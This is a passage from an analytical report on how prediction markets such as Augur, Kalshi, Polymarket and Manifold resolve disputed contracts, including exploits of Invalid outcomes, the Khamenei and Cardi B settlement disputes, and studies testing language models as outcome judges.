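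The market's author can expect to profit without being sure of the ruling. If Yes has no real chance, a Yes share is worth 50 cents times the probability of Invalid, so buying at 5 cents is profitable on average whenever that probability is above 10%.

But the flaw has to be hidden. If every trader knew that the market would be ruled Invalid, Yes and No would both trade at about 50 cents, and the author would have nothing to gain. The scheme works best with a mistake that buyers overlook but reporters later notice, such as a wrong time zone in the small print.

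Authors had to post a validity bond, which they lost if reporters ruled the market Invalid. But Binance pointed out that the bond did not grow with the size of the market. If the bond was $100, an author who gained 45 cents a share would recover it with 223 shares and profit from any beyond that. Augur co-founder Joey Krug told BreakerMag in *Core Developer Says Augur’s Working on a Fix for Invalid Market Scam* that the bond was supposed to rise when many recent markets had been Invalid, but a bug prevented this.

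Peterson and colleagues had foreseen a different trick. A market's author could name her own website as the source and change the answer there after every report, so that honest reporters lost money whichever answer won. They recommended that reporters coordinate to settle such markets as Invalid. Under the rules of Augur's first version, an Invalid outcome would have paid an author who had bought the unlikely side.

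### The House of Representatives and the price of ether

One of Augur's first large markets was "Which party will control the House after 2018 U.S. Midterm Election?" The Block's *Auguring the 2018 U.S. Midterm Elections* (2018) followed it as one of the two most active midterm markets on the platform, and trading exceeded $2 million, according to Binance. The market's dates were a problem because the Democrats won the House in November, but the market ended in December, before the new members took office on January 3, 2019.

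This left three possible answers. Most people probably took the question to be about who had won the election, so they would have answered the Democrats. A literal reader could answer the Republicans, who still controlled the House when the market ended. A cautious reporter might have chosen Invalid because the text did not say when control would be judged.

Binance reports that some traders sold Democratic shares in the hope that the Republicans would be declared the winners. A trader who sold at 90 cents would have gained 90 cents a share from that ruling and 40 cents from a ruling of Invalid. The market settled as Democrats, which matched the likely purpose of the question. Binance believes the market's author made the wording vague on purpose, but it offers no evidence of this, and an author could easily have set such a date by mistake.

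The evidence of intent is stronger for a 2019 market on the price of ether at the end of March. Its three outcomes were below $100, between $100 and $1,000, and above $1,000. The details specified the price at the end of March 31 in Universal Time, but the market expired about six hours earlier. The Next Web (2019) warned of the problem on March 20, while people could still trade. The account that created this market then opened another for the end of April with a similar flaw.

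As Binance described the scheme, a market's creator includes one outcome that looks almost certain and trades between several of their own accounts to make the market look popular. They then offer shares in the likely outcome at a price that looks like a bargain but is well above what Invalid would pay. In the March market, buyers of the middle range had put in nearly twice as much as the people on the other side, which suggests a price of about 66 cents a share. An Invalid ruling would have paid them 33 cents, half of what they had put in. The sellers, who had put in about 34 cents, would have held the other two outcomes and received 67 cents.

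The market's own reporter had staked only 0.593 REP, worth a little over $5. One website for trading on Augur displayed a warning about the market, but another did not. Traders had exchanged more than 4,000 ether by the time the market expired. Binance published its analysis before the market settled, so the analysis gives the possible results but not the actual one.

Krug replied that the concern was overblown because one person had made nearly all of these markets, according to CryptoSlate's *Binance uncovers “design flaw attack” for Augur prediction markets*. That suggests the abuse was not yet widespread, but copycats had appeared by the time of Binance's report. Even one persistent market creator could do a lot of damage on a platform with so few busy markets.

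### Invalid as something to buy

To fix the problem, the developers let people trade Invalid like any other outcome. They announced the change before the March market expired and released it with the second version of Augur on July 28, 2020, the launch date given in The Block's *Augur sets launch date for v2 of its decentralized prediction market* (2020). According to the exchange Gemini, holders of Yes and No now receive nothing if the market is Invalid.

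| Share | First version, if Invalid | Second version, if Invalid |
|---|---|---|
| Unlikely side | 50 cents | Nothing |
| Likely side | 50 cents | Nothing |
| Invalid | Not for sale | $1 |

Anyone who buys the unlikely side of a flawed market at 5 cents now loses the 5 cents if the market resolves as Invalid. The market's author could still buy Invalid, which at 5 cents would return twenty times the stake instead of ten. But this is an open bet against the author's own text, and the buying raises the price of Invalid, which gives other traders a reason to look for the flaw.

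Traders who overlook the flaw are worse off than before, because they lose their whole stake instead of about half. But traders can now insure against an Invalid outcome by buying Invalid shares. If Yes costs 92 cents and Invalid costs 3, someone who buys one share of each pays 95 cents and receives $1 unless the market resolves to No.

The price of Invalid also separates doubts about a question's wording from doubts about the event. The Block's *Augur v2 introduces new features* (2019) quotes Augur's advice that steady offers to buy Invalid above 0.2 suggest a greater than 20% chance of that ruling, which should warn cautious users not to trade. When Yes costs 76 cents, No 4 and Invalid 20, traders think Yes has a 95% chance if the question is ruled valid (76 divided by 80). Polymarket has no separate price for invalidity, so when Yes shares in the Zelensky suit market cost 19 cents, nobody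 could tell how much of the doubt was about his clothes and how much about the rules. An Invalid price can also rise during trading if events expose a flaw in the wording, as Polymarket's limited American launch did with the word "live".

The Invalid price reflects how traders expect reporters to rule, though, not how well the text is written. The House market had a badly chosen date, but reporters settled it as Democrats, so anyone who bet on Invalid would have lost. A carefully written text can also have a high Invalid price if nobody is likely to know the answer in time. Low prices are unreliable because a trader who thinks Invalid is overpriced at 5 cents must tie up 95 cents, perhaps for months, to earn 5.

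A simple test would be whether, among markets where Invalid was priced at 20 cents, reporters ruled about a fifth Invalid. No such study appears to exist, and Augur may never have had enough trading to support one. According to ChainCatcher, only a few dozen people used the early platform. Omelchenko reported in *REP Jumps 50% in a Week as Dev Gets Community Support* that by October 2025 Augur had no active markets and its old interface no longer loaded properly. It follows from arithmetic that the new payouts removed the cheap bet on the losing side, but it remains unknown whether Invalid prices would have warned ordinary traders in time.

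Some newer platforms still use the original payout. CalledIt's *Invalid Markets* values every share in an Invalid market at 50 cents and calls the payment a refund, though it acknowledges that some people will get back less than they paid. Anyone who can both create a market there and trade in it would have the same incentive as Augur's early market creators.

### A fork staged as a test

Augur's revival began in March 2025 under the Lituus Foundation, which controls the project's funds and pays two teams to develop competing oracle designs. In June, Micah Zoltu, who co-wrote the white paper, began collecting REP to force a fork. Augur had never forked, so nobody knew whether token holders would take part. Zoltu also wanted the fork to remove holders who had stopped paying attention. By October, contributors had pledged 200,000 REP, knowing they would lose it because their role was to imitate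 an attacker.

In January 2026 the foundation proposed a new oracle, Augur Lituus. After a fork, it would create and auction new REP to replace the tokens that went elsewhere, so an attacker would have to buy control twice. The foundation put the cost of an attack at 134% of the value of all REP, up from 92% under the old design, according to The Defiant's *Augur Reveals Lituus Oracle Infra to Fight Market Manipulation Across DeFi*. But REP then traded at about 78 cents, down from a peak above $340. At that price, all 11 million tokens were worth $8.6 million, and an attack on the new system would cost about $11.5 million. Under the white paper's more cautious rule, the old system could protect only about $1.1 million in open interest.

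REP's low price also makes disruption cheap. Zoltu's 200,000 REP were worth about $156,000 in January. For roughly that sum, someone with no hope of winning a dispute could stop every market on Augur from settling for two months.

The test fork went ahead in 2026, on June 4 according to Coindar's *Augur (REP) Feed*, over a market about NASA's Artemis II moon mission. REP holders first staked against the mock attackers in what Augur's *Phase 1* calls an eight-week "Escalation Game". The Defiant's *Augur Unveils Augur Lituus To Solve Prediction Markets’ Biggest Unanswered Question*, a syndicated article promoting the project, describes the fork as a test under "real economic conditions", which is only partly true. Holders could lose real tokens, but the attackers had agreed to lose theirs, and no other active markets existed for a successful attacker to rob. The fork also can't show whether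 holders would agree on one universe if a question's wording supported two, because its question was about a widely reported space mission.

The share of REP that moved to the true universe would be the most useful result, because the white paper's security rule assumes that at least 20% will move. The 60-day window should have closed in early August, but news outlets do not appear to have reported the turnout or which universe won.

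## Companies and question authors as judges

Kalshi is an American exchange for bets on events, open since 2021 and registered with the CFTC. It decides the outcomes of its own markets, with no token vote, jury or fork. Manifold, where people bet play money, usually leaves the decision to whoever wrote the question. Traders on both platforms know who will judge, so the two platforms are a useful comparison with UMA, whose voters are mostly anonymous.

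### How Kalshi reaches a result

Kalshi files a contract's terms with the CFTC and certifies that they comply with the law. The terms name "source agencies" whose information determines the result, as Shepstone explains in *How Kalshi and Polymarket Settle Event Contracts (and Disputes)*. For a temperature contract, the source agency is the official weather service. For a crypto price, Kalshi takes one reading a second over the last minute, drops the highest and lowest 20%, and averages the rest. A burst of buying that lifts the price for ten seconds has little effect, because most or all of those readings are dropped.

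Kalshi's markets team then decides whether the event has happened. Traders can ask it to settle a market but can't force it to. The company can also refer a doubtful outcome to its Outcome Review Committee. According to Kalshi's January 2025 rulebook, the committee has three members, at least two of them directors from outside the company. It must decide within 24 hours, and its decision is final. Only Kalshi can start a review, whereas on Polymarket anyone with $750 can challenge a proposed outcome before the market pays out.

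Kalshi's rulebook forbids committee members from voting on matters they have an interest in. It also bars people from trading if they can influence the event or work for the source agency. UMA has no similar rule for its voters. But Kalshi lets an affiliated company trade on the exchange, provided it operates separately and has no inside information about settlements.

If nobody can determine the outcome, Kalshi may pay everyone at the last traded price. For example, if Yes last traded at 10 cents, Yes holders get 10 cents and No holders get 90. If Kalshi thinks that price is unfair, the committee divides the money. Paying the last traded price avoids the problem in Augur's first version, where someone could buy the unlikely side of a flawed market for 5 cents and collect 50.

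The drawback is that traders have less reason to correct a price that may soon decide their payout. Let q be the chance that Kalshi settles at the last price, and r the chance of Yes if it picks a winner instead. Someone who buys Yes at price p, and sees the price stay there, expects to gain

(1 − q) × (r − p)

If Yes costs 26 cents and r is 60%, the expected gain is 34 cents when Kalshi is certain to pick a winner. If there is a 90% chance that Kalshi will settle at the last price instead, the expected gain falls to 3.4 cents.

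Kalshi can change some terms during trading, much as Polymarket does with its clarifications. In October 2025 it used an emergency procedure to amend contracts it had already certified, as its *CFTC Emergency Rule Filing Regarding the Determination of Election Contracts* (2025) records. Kalshi files these changes with the CFTC, which can block them. In July 2026, Kalshi's *DCM Notice of Market Emergency and Emergency Rule Filing* (2026) announced another emergency rule, which would have forced the liquidation of certain contracts involving Michigan residents. The CFTC's *Order Staying Emergency Rule Filed by KalshiEX LLC* (2026) suspended the rule and required Kalshi to honour the trades, although that dispute was not about what a contract meant.

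### A leader who left office by dying

In January 2026 Kalshi opened a market called "Ali Khamenei out as Supreme Leader?" According to the summary on the trading page, the market would resolve to Yes if Khamenei, the leader of Iran, "leaves office before March 1, 2026". On February 28 American and Israeli strikes on Iran killed him. Kalshi paused trading at 2:59 p.m. Eastern time and announced that evening that it would not pay Yes holders $1.

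Kalshi relied on a clause covering a leader who "leaves solely because they have died", under which the market would settle at the last traded price before the death. The company said it did not offer markets that settle on death and that the clause was there to stop people profiting from a death.

Two traders, Risch and Gliksman, sued in a federal court in California on March 5. In *Class Action Complaint* (2026), they allege breach of contract, fraud and violations of consumer law. Risch had paid about $160, including fees, for 1,365 Yes contracts with deadlines in March and April, which would have paid $1,365 if death had counted as leaving office. The traders argue that the summary contained no exception for death and that, with an American fleet nearby, death was the most likely way for an 85-year-old autocrat to leave office. They estimate trading across all deadlines at about $54 million.

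Their complaint about disclosure looks stronger than their reading of the contract. In an email to users, Kalshi admitted that many "did not have a full understanding of the rules for this market", and it later called its wording "grammatically ambiguous". But if the clause was in the full terms from the start, Kalshi followed its own text, and the fault was in the summary, which left out the most important exception. If Kalshi added the clause after people had bought, the case would be closer to Polymarket's note on the Strategy market. Because Kalshi files its terms with the CFTC, a court should be able to check when the clause was added.

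The suit accuses Kalshi of avoiding payouts, but an exchange does not normally keep what it withholds from one side, so paying Yes holders less meant paying No holders more. However, Kalshi's affiliate, also a defendant, trades on the platform. If it held No contracts, a last-price settlement would have saved the group money. The lawsuit could reveal its positions.

Kalshi refunded the trading fees and covered some losses, paying a total of about $2.2 million. If people had bought after the death at more than the last price before it, Kalshi reimbursed the difference. If that last price was 10 cents, someone who had paid 40 cents would have received 10 cents from the settlement and 30 from Kalshi. They would have recovered what they paid but not received the $1 they had expected. News outlets do not appear to have reported a ruling in the case by early December 2026.

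On March 2, Kalshi proposed adding the exception to its general rulebook. According to DeFi Rate's *Kalshi Codifies Death Settlement Rule in CFTC Filing Amid Iran Market Backlash*, the amendment also lets the exchange halt trading if it reasonably believes someone's death is imminent. Prediction Desk's *Kalshi puts death in the fine print* adds that Kalshi may go back to the last price before traders knew of or "reasonably anticipated" the circumstances of the death. That phrase could cause its own disputes, since in Khamenei's case one trader could point to the morning of the attack and another to the arrival of the fleet weeks earlier.

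### Mistakes that publicity corrected

Some of Kalshi's errors did not involve interpretation. In January 2026 it wrongly settled several markets on how many games American football teams would win. The San Francisco 49ers won 12 games, but people who had bet on more than 10.5 got only their stakes back. A post about the mistake by Dustin Gouker, who writes the Event Horizon newsletter, drew more than a million views. Kalshi then paid the winners in full, as Event Horizon's *Why Wasn't Kalshi Paying Traders That Won NFL Futures Bets?* recounts. Someone who had paid 60 cents for a contract and received a refund got another 40 cents.

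Polymarket, by contrast, refused refunds after the mineral deal vote. But Kalshi's traders had no formal way to demand a correction. Shepstone also describes a 2025 market on the Oscars audience in which traders said Kalshi had paid the wrong side. Kalshi stood by its decision, and one trader wrote that the only recourse was to "yell at them in discord".

### Authors who judge their own questions

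On Manifold, anyone can write a question, and its author normally decides the answer. The blogger Scott Alexander described this as "proposer decides the resolution, caveat emptor", according to the index page *Manifold Markets*. This arrangement allows questions that no exchange would list, such as whether a particular user will read *War and Peace* this year. The author is often the only person who knows the answer.

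Authors may also bet on their own questions. Some promise in the description not to, but this is a custom rather than a general rule. Even an author who hasn't bet can have a lot of control over the answer. In *Is Polymarket more accurate than Manifold at p<0.05?*, a student writing an undergraduate thesis asked traders to predict one of its findings. The student would choose the pairs of markets to compare and would "probably" use prices from one week before settlement. A different date or sample could change the answer even if the student acted honestly, so traders were partly betting on the student's choice of method.

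Manifold's moderators can correct a clearly wrong result or settle a question that its author has abandoned. A market can also end as "N/A", which cancels it and returns the play money. Manifold can do this, unlike Augur, because it records every trade itself. But cancellation can favor an author who has bet on the question. If the author bet 500 units on No and the event happens, a Yes result would lose them those units, while N/A would return the units and deny the Yes bettors their winnings.

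Manifold also uses a language model to turn authors' comments into dated additions to the question, labelled as AI summaries. Traders can then find a clarification without reading a long discussion, but they may mistake an author's casual remark for a rule.

A 2023 market called "Whales vs Minnows" showed that a question can have a loophole even if everyone agrees on its meaning. Its outcome depended on the positions large and small traders took in the market itself, so people could try to change the answer instead of predicting it. Users call questions that reward this kind of spending "whalebait". An honest judge can't solve the problem, because the manipulated outcome is correct under the rule.

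Another dispute that year concerned a trader's inside knowledge. The Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, wanted Manifold to delete a market that appeared to reveal its upcoming statement on the risk of human extinction from AI. One trader had already signed the statement and had heard when it would appear. According to *A Manifold Market "Leaked" the AI Extinction Statement*, she stayed up refreshing the page and bet as soon as the statement was public. A commenter on that piece thought people should not trade on such information but was uneasy about Manifold deciding which markets to remove. Kalshi's rulebook explicitly bans insider trading, but enforcing the ban requires knowing who the traders are.

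### Near-identical contracts on different platforms

If two platforms settle the same question differently, the reason may be the judge or the wording. Gebele and Matthes (2026), in *Semantic Non-Fungibility and Violations of the Law of One Price*, offer the broadest evidence on the wording. They collected 102,275 events, excluding sports, from ten platforms up to August 2025. A program found the most similar questions on other platforms, and a language model then compared their rules. About 6% of the events had a related market on another platform. Among these, the model classified 1,501 groups of markets as equivalent. Based on checks by human annotators, fewer than 2% of matches were false.

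Even the most heavily traded pairs of matching markets typically had price gaps of 2–4% after trading costs. If Yes costs 60 cents on one platform and No costs 37 cents on the other, buying both for 97 cents should return $1 whatever happens. Gebele and Matthes argue that such gaps persist mainly because traders must lock up money until both markets settle. At 5% annual interest, locking up 97 cents for three months costs about 1.2 cents, or about 40% of the 3-cent profit.

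The risk of inconsistent settlements could explain some of the rest. If there is a 3% chance that both shares will turn out worthless, the expected profit is zero before interest. Gebele and Matthes assume that every market settles according to its stated rules, so we cannot tell from their price gaps how much traders worry about the judges.

Gebele and Matthes also compared the rules and, where available, the results of the markets they had labelled equivalent, and found only one exception. Both platforms had asked about the highest temperature in New York, but Kalshi used the weather station in Central Park and Polymarket used the one at LaGuardia Airport. Both the human annotator and the program had missed the difference. This suggests that different judges seldom disagree when the rules match, although they do not report how many pairs had results to compare.

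The 2024 presidential election shows how a difference in wording can affect prices without changing how the contracts resolve. Polymarket's contract depended on news networks declaring a winner, and Kalshi's on who was inaugurated. Before the networks called the race, the prices differed by about 3 cents on average and by as much as 7 cents for sustained periods. Someone who bought one Yes share on Trump at Polymarket and one No share at Kalshi would have collected $2 if the networks had declared him the winner but he had never taken office. Trump won and took office, so both contracts resolved to Yes.

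### One halftime show, two settlements

The contracts on whether Cardi B performed in Bad Bunny's 2026 Super Bowl show settled differently. She danced but did not audibly sing. Event Horizon's *Did Cardi B 'Perform' During The Super Bowl Halftime Show?* (2026) quotes from both sets of rules.

| | Kalshi | Polymarket |
|---|---|---|
| What counts as performing | Dancing is one example, but dancing on stage without singing or playing an instrument does not count | Performing "live and in person", with no further definition |
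| Who decides | Kalshi | UMA's oracle |
| Possible payouts | $1 to one side, the last price, or a division by the committee | $1 to one side, or 50 cents to each |
| Result | 26 cents for Yes, 74 cents for No | $1 for Yes |

A reader of the newsletter argued that Kalshi's rules also supported Yes. The question was whether she "performs", which the contract defined to include dancing, and guest appearances in another artist's performance counted. On this reading, the exclusion of dancing only limited what counted as "a performance", and Bad Bunny had certainly given one. But the terms the reader quoted also described guest appearances as involving vocals or instruments. Lawyers often let a specific provision override a general one, which would favour No unless she sang.

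Singing therefore mattered under Kalshi's text but not under Polymarket's. Front Office Sports (2026) quotes a person familiar with Kalshi's handling of the market as saying that Cardi B might only have been "mouthing" the words. That doubt gave Kalshi good reason to hesitate, but it mattered much less on Polymarket, where voters could rely on the footage and on news reports that generally described her as performing. The same judge, applying both texts carefully, could have reached a different result on each market.

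The 26-cent payout, by contrast, depended on Kalshi's power as judge to pay the last price. Under Kalshi's wording, UMA's voters could have answered only Yes, No or 50-50. People had set that last price after the show by trading on their guesses about how Kalshi would rule. Kalshi treated it as fair value, according to Front Office Sports, though it was closer to a forecast of Kalshi's decision than to a measure of whether she had performed.

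A trader who held Yes on Kalshi and No on Polymarket, expecting one of the two to pay out whatever happened, received only 26 cents for the pair. A trader with the opposite positions received $1.74. According to Shepstone, one Yes holder on Kalshi complained to the CFTC and asked for $3,700. That equals the missing 74 cents on 5,000 contracts.

Isolating the effect of the judge would require Kalshi's committee and UMA's voters to decide the same dispute under the same text. Researchers could give each platform's past cases to the other's judges, with the results hidden. This test would still leave out the financial stakes, which may affect UMA's voters in particular.

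### A company or an anonymous vote

Kalshi has a legal duty to its customers and enough money to compensate them. The Khamenei plaintiffs could name five Kalshi companies as defendants and seek internal documents. Traders who lose a UMA vote can sue Polymarket, but they would struggle to find most of the voters.

Courts can also interpret ambiguous wording against Kalshi and make the company pay, which gives it a reason to write clearer rules. UMA's voters do not write the rules they apply.

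But Kalshi earns fees from the markets it judges. Risch and Gliksman allege that it kept promoting the Khamenei market on social media, and kept accepting trades, while reports of his death were spreading. In a complaint that Shepstone quotes, the Massachusetts attorney general objects that Kalshi "writes the rules for the contract, determines the basis for settlement" and keeps the whole process inside the company. Kalshi also has a reason to please large customers and avoid bad publicity. Settling at the last price can therefore be attractive, since the company does not have to declare either side wrong.

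UMA's voters have no customers to please, although some have bets of their own. No manager can tell them how to vote, but a few large token holders or a clarification from Polymarket can strongly influence the result. Their votes are public, while Kalshi makes its decisions internally. However, Kalshi named the rule it used in the Cardi B market and explained the ambiguity, which is more explanation than a UMA vote provides.

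A mistake at Kalshi can also affect other companies' customers. Several betting apps send their users' trades to Kalshi, and one of them, Underdog, says in *Settlement Issues & Disputes* that it does not reverse Kalshi's settlements.

Nobody has shown which kind of judge makes fewer mistakes. Shepstone lists five contested cases for each platform, but these cases attracted attention and are not a representative sample. Polymarket's public log of challenges at least shows which outcomes someone was willing to pay to contest. Kalshi's traders cannot post a challenge, so an error may stay hidden unless the people who lost money draw enough attention to it.

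## Tests of language models as judges

Language models are easier to test than Kalshi's committee or UMA's voters because a model can decide the same dispute a hundred times, with different rules or evidence each time, without any trader gaining or losing money. Since 2025, several teams have given a language model the text of a contract and some evidence, asked it for the outcome, and compared its answer with the actual result.

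### Disputed markets from Polymarket

Wen and colleagues had little success predicting disputes from the rules, but got better results when they asked models to settle the disputes. They chose 259 Polymarket markets that had settled after traders challenged them. Five models with web search applied Polymarket's rules to each market. Each model answered three times, and its most frequent answer counted as its verdict.

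| Model | Matched the settlement | Gave the same answer all three times |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 89.58% | 87.64% |
| Qwen Max | 89.19% | 96.14% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 88.03% | 95.75% |
| GPT-4o | 78.38% | 64.09% |
| GPT-4o, search version | 71.43% | 86.10% |

The top three models differ by only four markets, too few to rank them. Consistency was also a poor predictor of accuracy. The search version of GPT-4o gave consistent answers more often than the ordinary version but matched fewer settlements. Qwen Max did not match 28 settlements, but its answers varied on only 10 markets, so it must have given the same mismatched answer three times in at least 18 cases.

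### What a match with the settlement is worth

Wen and colleagues counted each market's settlement as the right answer. In markets that went to a UMA vote, they therefore graded the models against the same voters whose judgment critics question. A model that answered Yes in the Zelensky suit market would have been marked wrong, although the market's text seems to have supported Yes better than No.

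If 5% of the settlements were wrong and a model matched 90% of all settlements, its accuracy would be 85% if it repeated all the voters' mistakes and 95% if it repeated none of them. People who had seen neither answer could judge the 27 markets on which DeepSeek and the settlement differed, to find out which figure is closer.

Many of the 259 markets may never have reached a vote, because Wen and colleagues required only one challenge. They give a typical history as a proposal, a challenge, a second proposal and a settlement, which happens when nobody challenges the second proposal. In such cases the first proposal was often premature, and the answer had become obvious by the time of the second. A settled market also cannot have "too early" as its final result, so the test leaves out the answer that UMA's voters give most often.

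The models may also have seen the results. The prompt told them to use only information from before UMA's decision, but a search engine can still return later pages, and an article about the suit market is likely to mention how it ended. Even a model that followed the instruction could have looked at market prices. In the suit market, the traders' favourite on the day of the final review matched the verdict. Comparing the models' answers with the last price before each decision would show how much they added to the traders' forecast.

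Wen and colleagues compared their models with chance, but a judge that always gives the most common answer usually does better than chance. They did not report how many of their markets settled as No. In two other collections of questions described below, 59% and about 71% did. If 71% of the 259 markets settled as No, a judge that always answered No would have matched about 183 outcomes. The search version of GPT-4o matched 185, while DeepSeek matched 232.

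### Ordinary questions

Other tests used mostly undisputed questions. Vass, Ward and Zintus-art (2025), in *Empirical Evidence in AI Oracle Development*, tested a system for Chainlink on 1,660 Polymarket outcomes, each with more than $100,000 of trading. GPT-4o rewrote each question with explicit dates, then a search service collected full web pages, and the model extracted the answer from them. The system was right 89.3% of the time.

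GPT-4o's mistakes often involved time, such as whether an interest rate rise came before or after an economic report. Vass and colleagues found that adding explicit dates to a question consistently improved accuracy, but gave no figures. Kota pointed out that they also did not exclude outcomes GPT-4o might have learned in training. Heavily traded markets tend to get more press coverage than most, which could make their outcomes more likely to appear in training data.

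UMA built its own judge, the Optimistic Truth Bot, which publishes recommendations on X as OOTruthBot. An earlier prototype was about 60% accurate, according to UMA's *AI Is Helping Us Find the Truth. Here's How* (2025). The new version sends open questions to a web search model. For prices and scores, it writes a short program that fetches the number directly. A final component checks the answer and can send it back.

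UMA (2025) reported that by June 2025 the bot had processed more than 3,000 markets with about 78% accuracy, or 95% excluding "too early" and 50-50 outcomes. For both figures to be true, the second must exclude at least 18% of the markets (78 divided by 95 is 82%). UMA attributes most of the gap to caution, because the bot waits when its evidence is weak, but deciding whether it is time to settle is a large part of the bot's job.

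The bot also depends on the traders. UMA (2025) explained that it runs only after a human has proposed an answer, and that it rejects the answer if the market price implies at least 85% confidence in a different one. In the market on Trump and Xi, a large voter's announcement pushed Yes above 95 cents, and at that point the bot would have rejected No, the eventual result.

Kota controlled the evidence more carefully. The test used 1,189 Kalshi questions that closed in May 2025 or later, to reduce the chance that models had learned the results in training. For each question, a search engine supplied up to ten sources published no later than a day after the market's resolution date. Three models received the same sources and answered Yes or No, with reasons and a confidence score. The models were DeepSeek V3, Llama 3.3 and one from OpenAI, which Kota calls GPT-5 Nano when describing the method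 and GPT-4o in the results.

The three tests used different questions, so the table is better for comparing topics within a test than for comparing the systems.

| Topic | Chainlink | UMA's bot | Kota's models, voting together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sports | 99.7% | 99.3%, including asset prices | 92.9% |
| Crypto | 85.0% | Prices included above | 66.1% |
| Politics | 84.3% | Not given | 79.4% |
| Whether someone will say a word | Not given | 72%, without "too early" | 80.8% |
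| All questions | 89.3% | 78% | 83.4% |

The models in Kota's test did badly on crypto questions partly because they had only articles to work from, whereas UMA's bot could get the price from an exchange. A better source would fix many of these errors without any improvement in the model.

### Three judges and the same mistake

Kota mainly asked whether several models judge better together than alone. Individual models were right between 81.24% and 82.42% of the time, well above the 59% for always answering No. Taking a majority vote raised accuracy to 82.93%. Giving more weight to confident answers raised it to 83.43%, one percentage point above the best single model.

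Theory would predict a much larger gain. If each of three judges is right with probability p, and their errors are independent, the majority is right with probability

p³ + 3p²(1 − p)

At p = 0.82, this is 0.551 (the chance that all three are right) plus 0.363 (the chance that exactly two are), or about 91%. The same arithmetic gives the expected number of questions in each group, which can be compared with the results.

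| Models that were right | Expected if errors were independent | Kota's result |
|---|---|---|
| All three | 656 | 864 |
| Two | 432 | 122 |
| One | 95 | 89 |
| None | 7 | 114 |

The majority was wrong on the questions in the last two rows. The number of questions that only one model got right is close to the prediction, so almost all of the shortfall comes from the 114 questions that all three models got wrong, which no method of counting their votes could have corrected.

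Some of these errors came from the shared evidence. One question was whether the actor Glen Powell would host an episode of *Saturday Night Live* in its 51st season. He did, but none of the ten sources mentioned it, and all three models answered No because he was missing from the lists of hosts. Another question concerned the level of the S&P 500 share index in 2025, and the search returned only forecasts from 2023 and 2024. The models again answered No, as if a lack of reports meant that the event had not happened. Letting each model run its own search might have reduced some of these errors.

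Other errors came from how the models read the question. Kalshi had asked whether "Star" would appear on a Taylor Swift album, and the rules made clear that this meant the word in the lyrics. One model took "Star" to be a performer, and all three wrongly answered No. On a question about cuts to Medicaid, the American health programme for people on low incomes, all three worked out that the cuts would probably pass the $800 billion threshold. They answered No because no source confirmed that the bill had become law, which a person might have checked.

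Models from different companies are trained on much of the same text, so they may share biases even when given separate evidence. For this reason, Vass and colleagues doubted that a consensus of models would remove those biases. Schuh's calculation for panels of human jurors likewise depends on the jurors' errors being independent.

Kota also let the models debate. Each received the other two models' answers and reasons and could then change its own answer. Accuracy was 76.11%, which Kota blames on confident models with wrong answers persuading models with right ones.

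The counts don't support this explanation. The models changed only 88 of 3,567 answers, 45 from right to wrong and 43 from wrong to right. That is a net loss of two answers, while the gap between debate and a simple majority vote is about 80 questions. On the 1,002 questions where the models agreed before any debate, they were right 80% of the time, compared with 88% for unanimous answers in the first experiment. Most of the drop must therefore have happened before the models read each other's arguments, perhaps because of a difference in the prompts or between the runs. The experiment is weak evidence against debate, and it suggests that a small change in set-up may lower accuracy by several points.

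### Leaving the hard cases to people

Disagreement among the models helped identify unreliable answers. When they split two to one, the majority was right only 57.82% of the time. When they were unanimous and their average confidence was above the median of 0.91, they were right 97.87% of the time, with 12 errors in 563 questions (47% of the total). Kota proposes settling such questions automatically and sending the rest to human judges.

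*Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (Allen, Anchuri and colleagues, 2026) lists this as one of three ways to handle a model's errors. The others are to use models only where a system can tolerate mistakes, and to let humans arbitrate when someone challenges an answer.

An accuracy of 97.87% may still be too low for an oracle. Suppose a model settled 47% of the Polymarket markets that Mahrous and Di Pietro checked for disputes, and got 2.1% of those wrong. It would produce about 5,300 wrong answers, more than three times the number of disputes they found. The figure could be lower, because Polymarket has a larger share of short price markets that a program can settle. It could be higher, because Kota chose the confidence cut-off and measured accuracy on the same questions.

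The half of questions resolved automatically would probably be mostly ones that nobody would have disputed. Automating them would save proposers work, but UMA's voters would still have to settle disputes such as whether an announcement counts as a signed peace deal.

### A newer test on cleaner questions

The models in all these tests are old. *Automating Forecasting Question Generation and Resolution for AI Evaluation* (Bosse, Mühlbacher and colleagues, 2026) used models from late 2025, which stronger ones have since replaced. Three copies of Gemini 3 Pro searched the web and settled 1,499 questions in January 2026. Their answers differed on 131 questions, so Claude Opus 4.5 also answered those to break the tie.

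An expert forecaster then settled 100 of the questions by hand, taking about 13 minutes each, and found four errors. Bosse and colleagues estimate from this sample that the error rate is 4.9%, with a 95% interval from 1.6% to 9.8%. The forecaster's answers are a better standard than a token vote, because the forecaster had no reason to match anybody else. A judge that always said No would have agreed with the system about 71% of the time.

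But the questions were unusually clear. Other models had written more than 14,000 of them and thrown out any they did not rate as "great" for clarity and almost certain to be resolvable. Even so, outside experts who reviewed 149 questions thought 12 were ambiguous or otherwise flawed. A market platform could screen its drafts the same way, though this would not catch flaws that only later events expose.

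The judges were weakest at recognising questions with no valid answer. The forecaster cancelled three of the 100 questions because the required data did not exist, and the system identified only one of them. On their own, the Gemini judges would not have cancelled any of the 1,499. Bosse and colleagues explain that Gemini tended to accept search snippets without checking whether the rules allowed that source.

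The same habit would matter in a market where the rules and the news differ. In a16z crypto's *How AI judges can scale prediction markets*, the political economist Andrew Hall describes a contract on when a US government shutdown would end. Donald Trump signed the funding bill on November 12, but the contract's rules relied on the Office of Personnel Management's website, which didn't change until November 13. A judge that trusted the headlines would have chosen November 12 instead of the 13th, the correct date under the rules.

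### The same question in different words

A better search engine won't settle a dispute over what a word such as "suit" means in a contract. US Chief Justice John Roberts has suggested that the most useful way to find a word's ordinary meaning might be to ask 100 ordinary speakers of English. Some legal scholars hope that language models could replace such a poll because they have learned from the writing of millions of people.

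*Prompting from the bench* (2025) tests this idea on a large set of legal scenarios with systematically varied prompts. It concludes that training on huge amounts of text is not enough to prepare models for the task. It also cites work by Choi, who found that answers to legal questions depended considerably on the wording of the prompt, across various models and training methods. Other research it cites found that the order of the options in a multiple-choice question could change a model's score.

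The problem also occurs outside law, where small changes of phrasing can reverse a model's choice. *Knowing the Facts but Choosing the Shortcut* (2025) examines how models compare two things, for instance by size. One check is whether accuracy changes when the question asks for the smaller of the two instead of the larger, although anyone who can answer one version can answer the other.

Wen and colleagues repeated an identical prompt three times, so their stability figures don't measure this. Consider three ways to put the Zelensky question to a model:

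- Did Zelensky wear a suit?
- Was the outfit that Zelensky wore a suit?
- Did credible reports say that Zelensky wore a suit?

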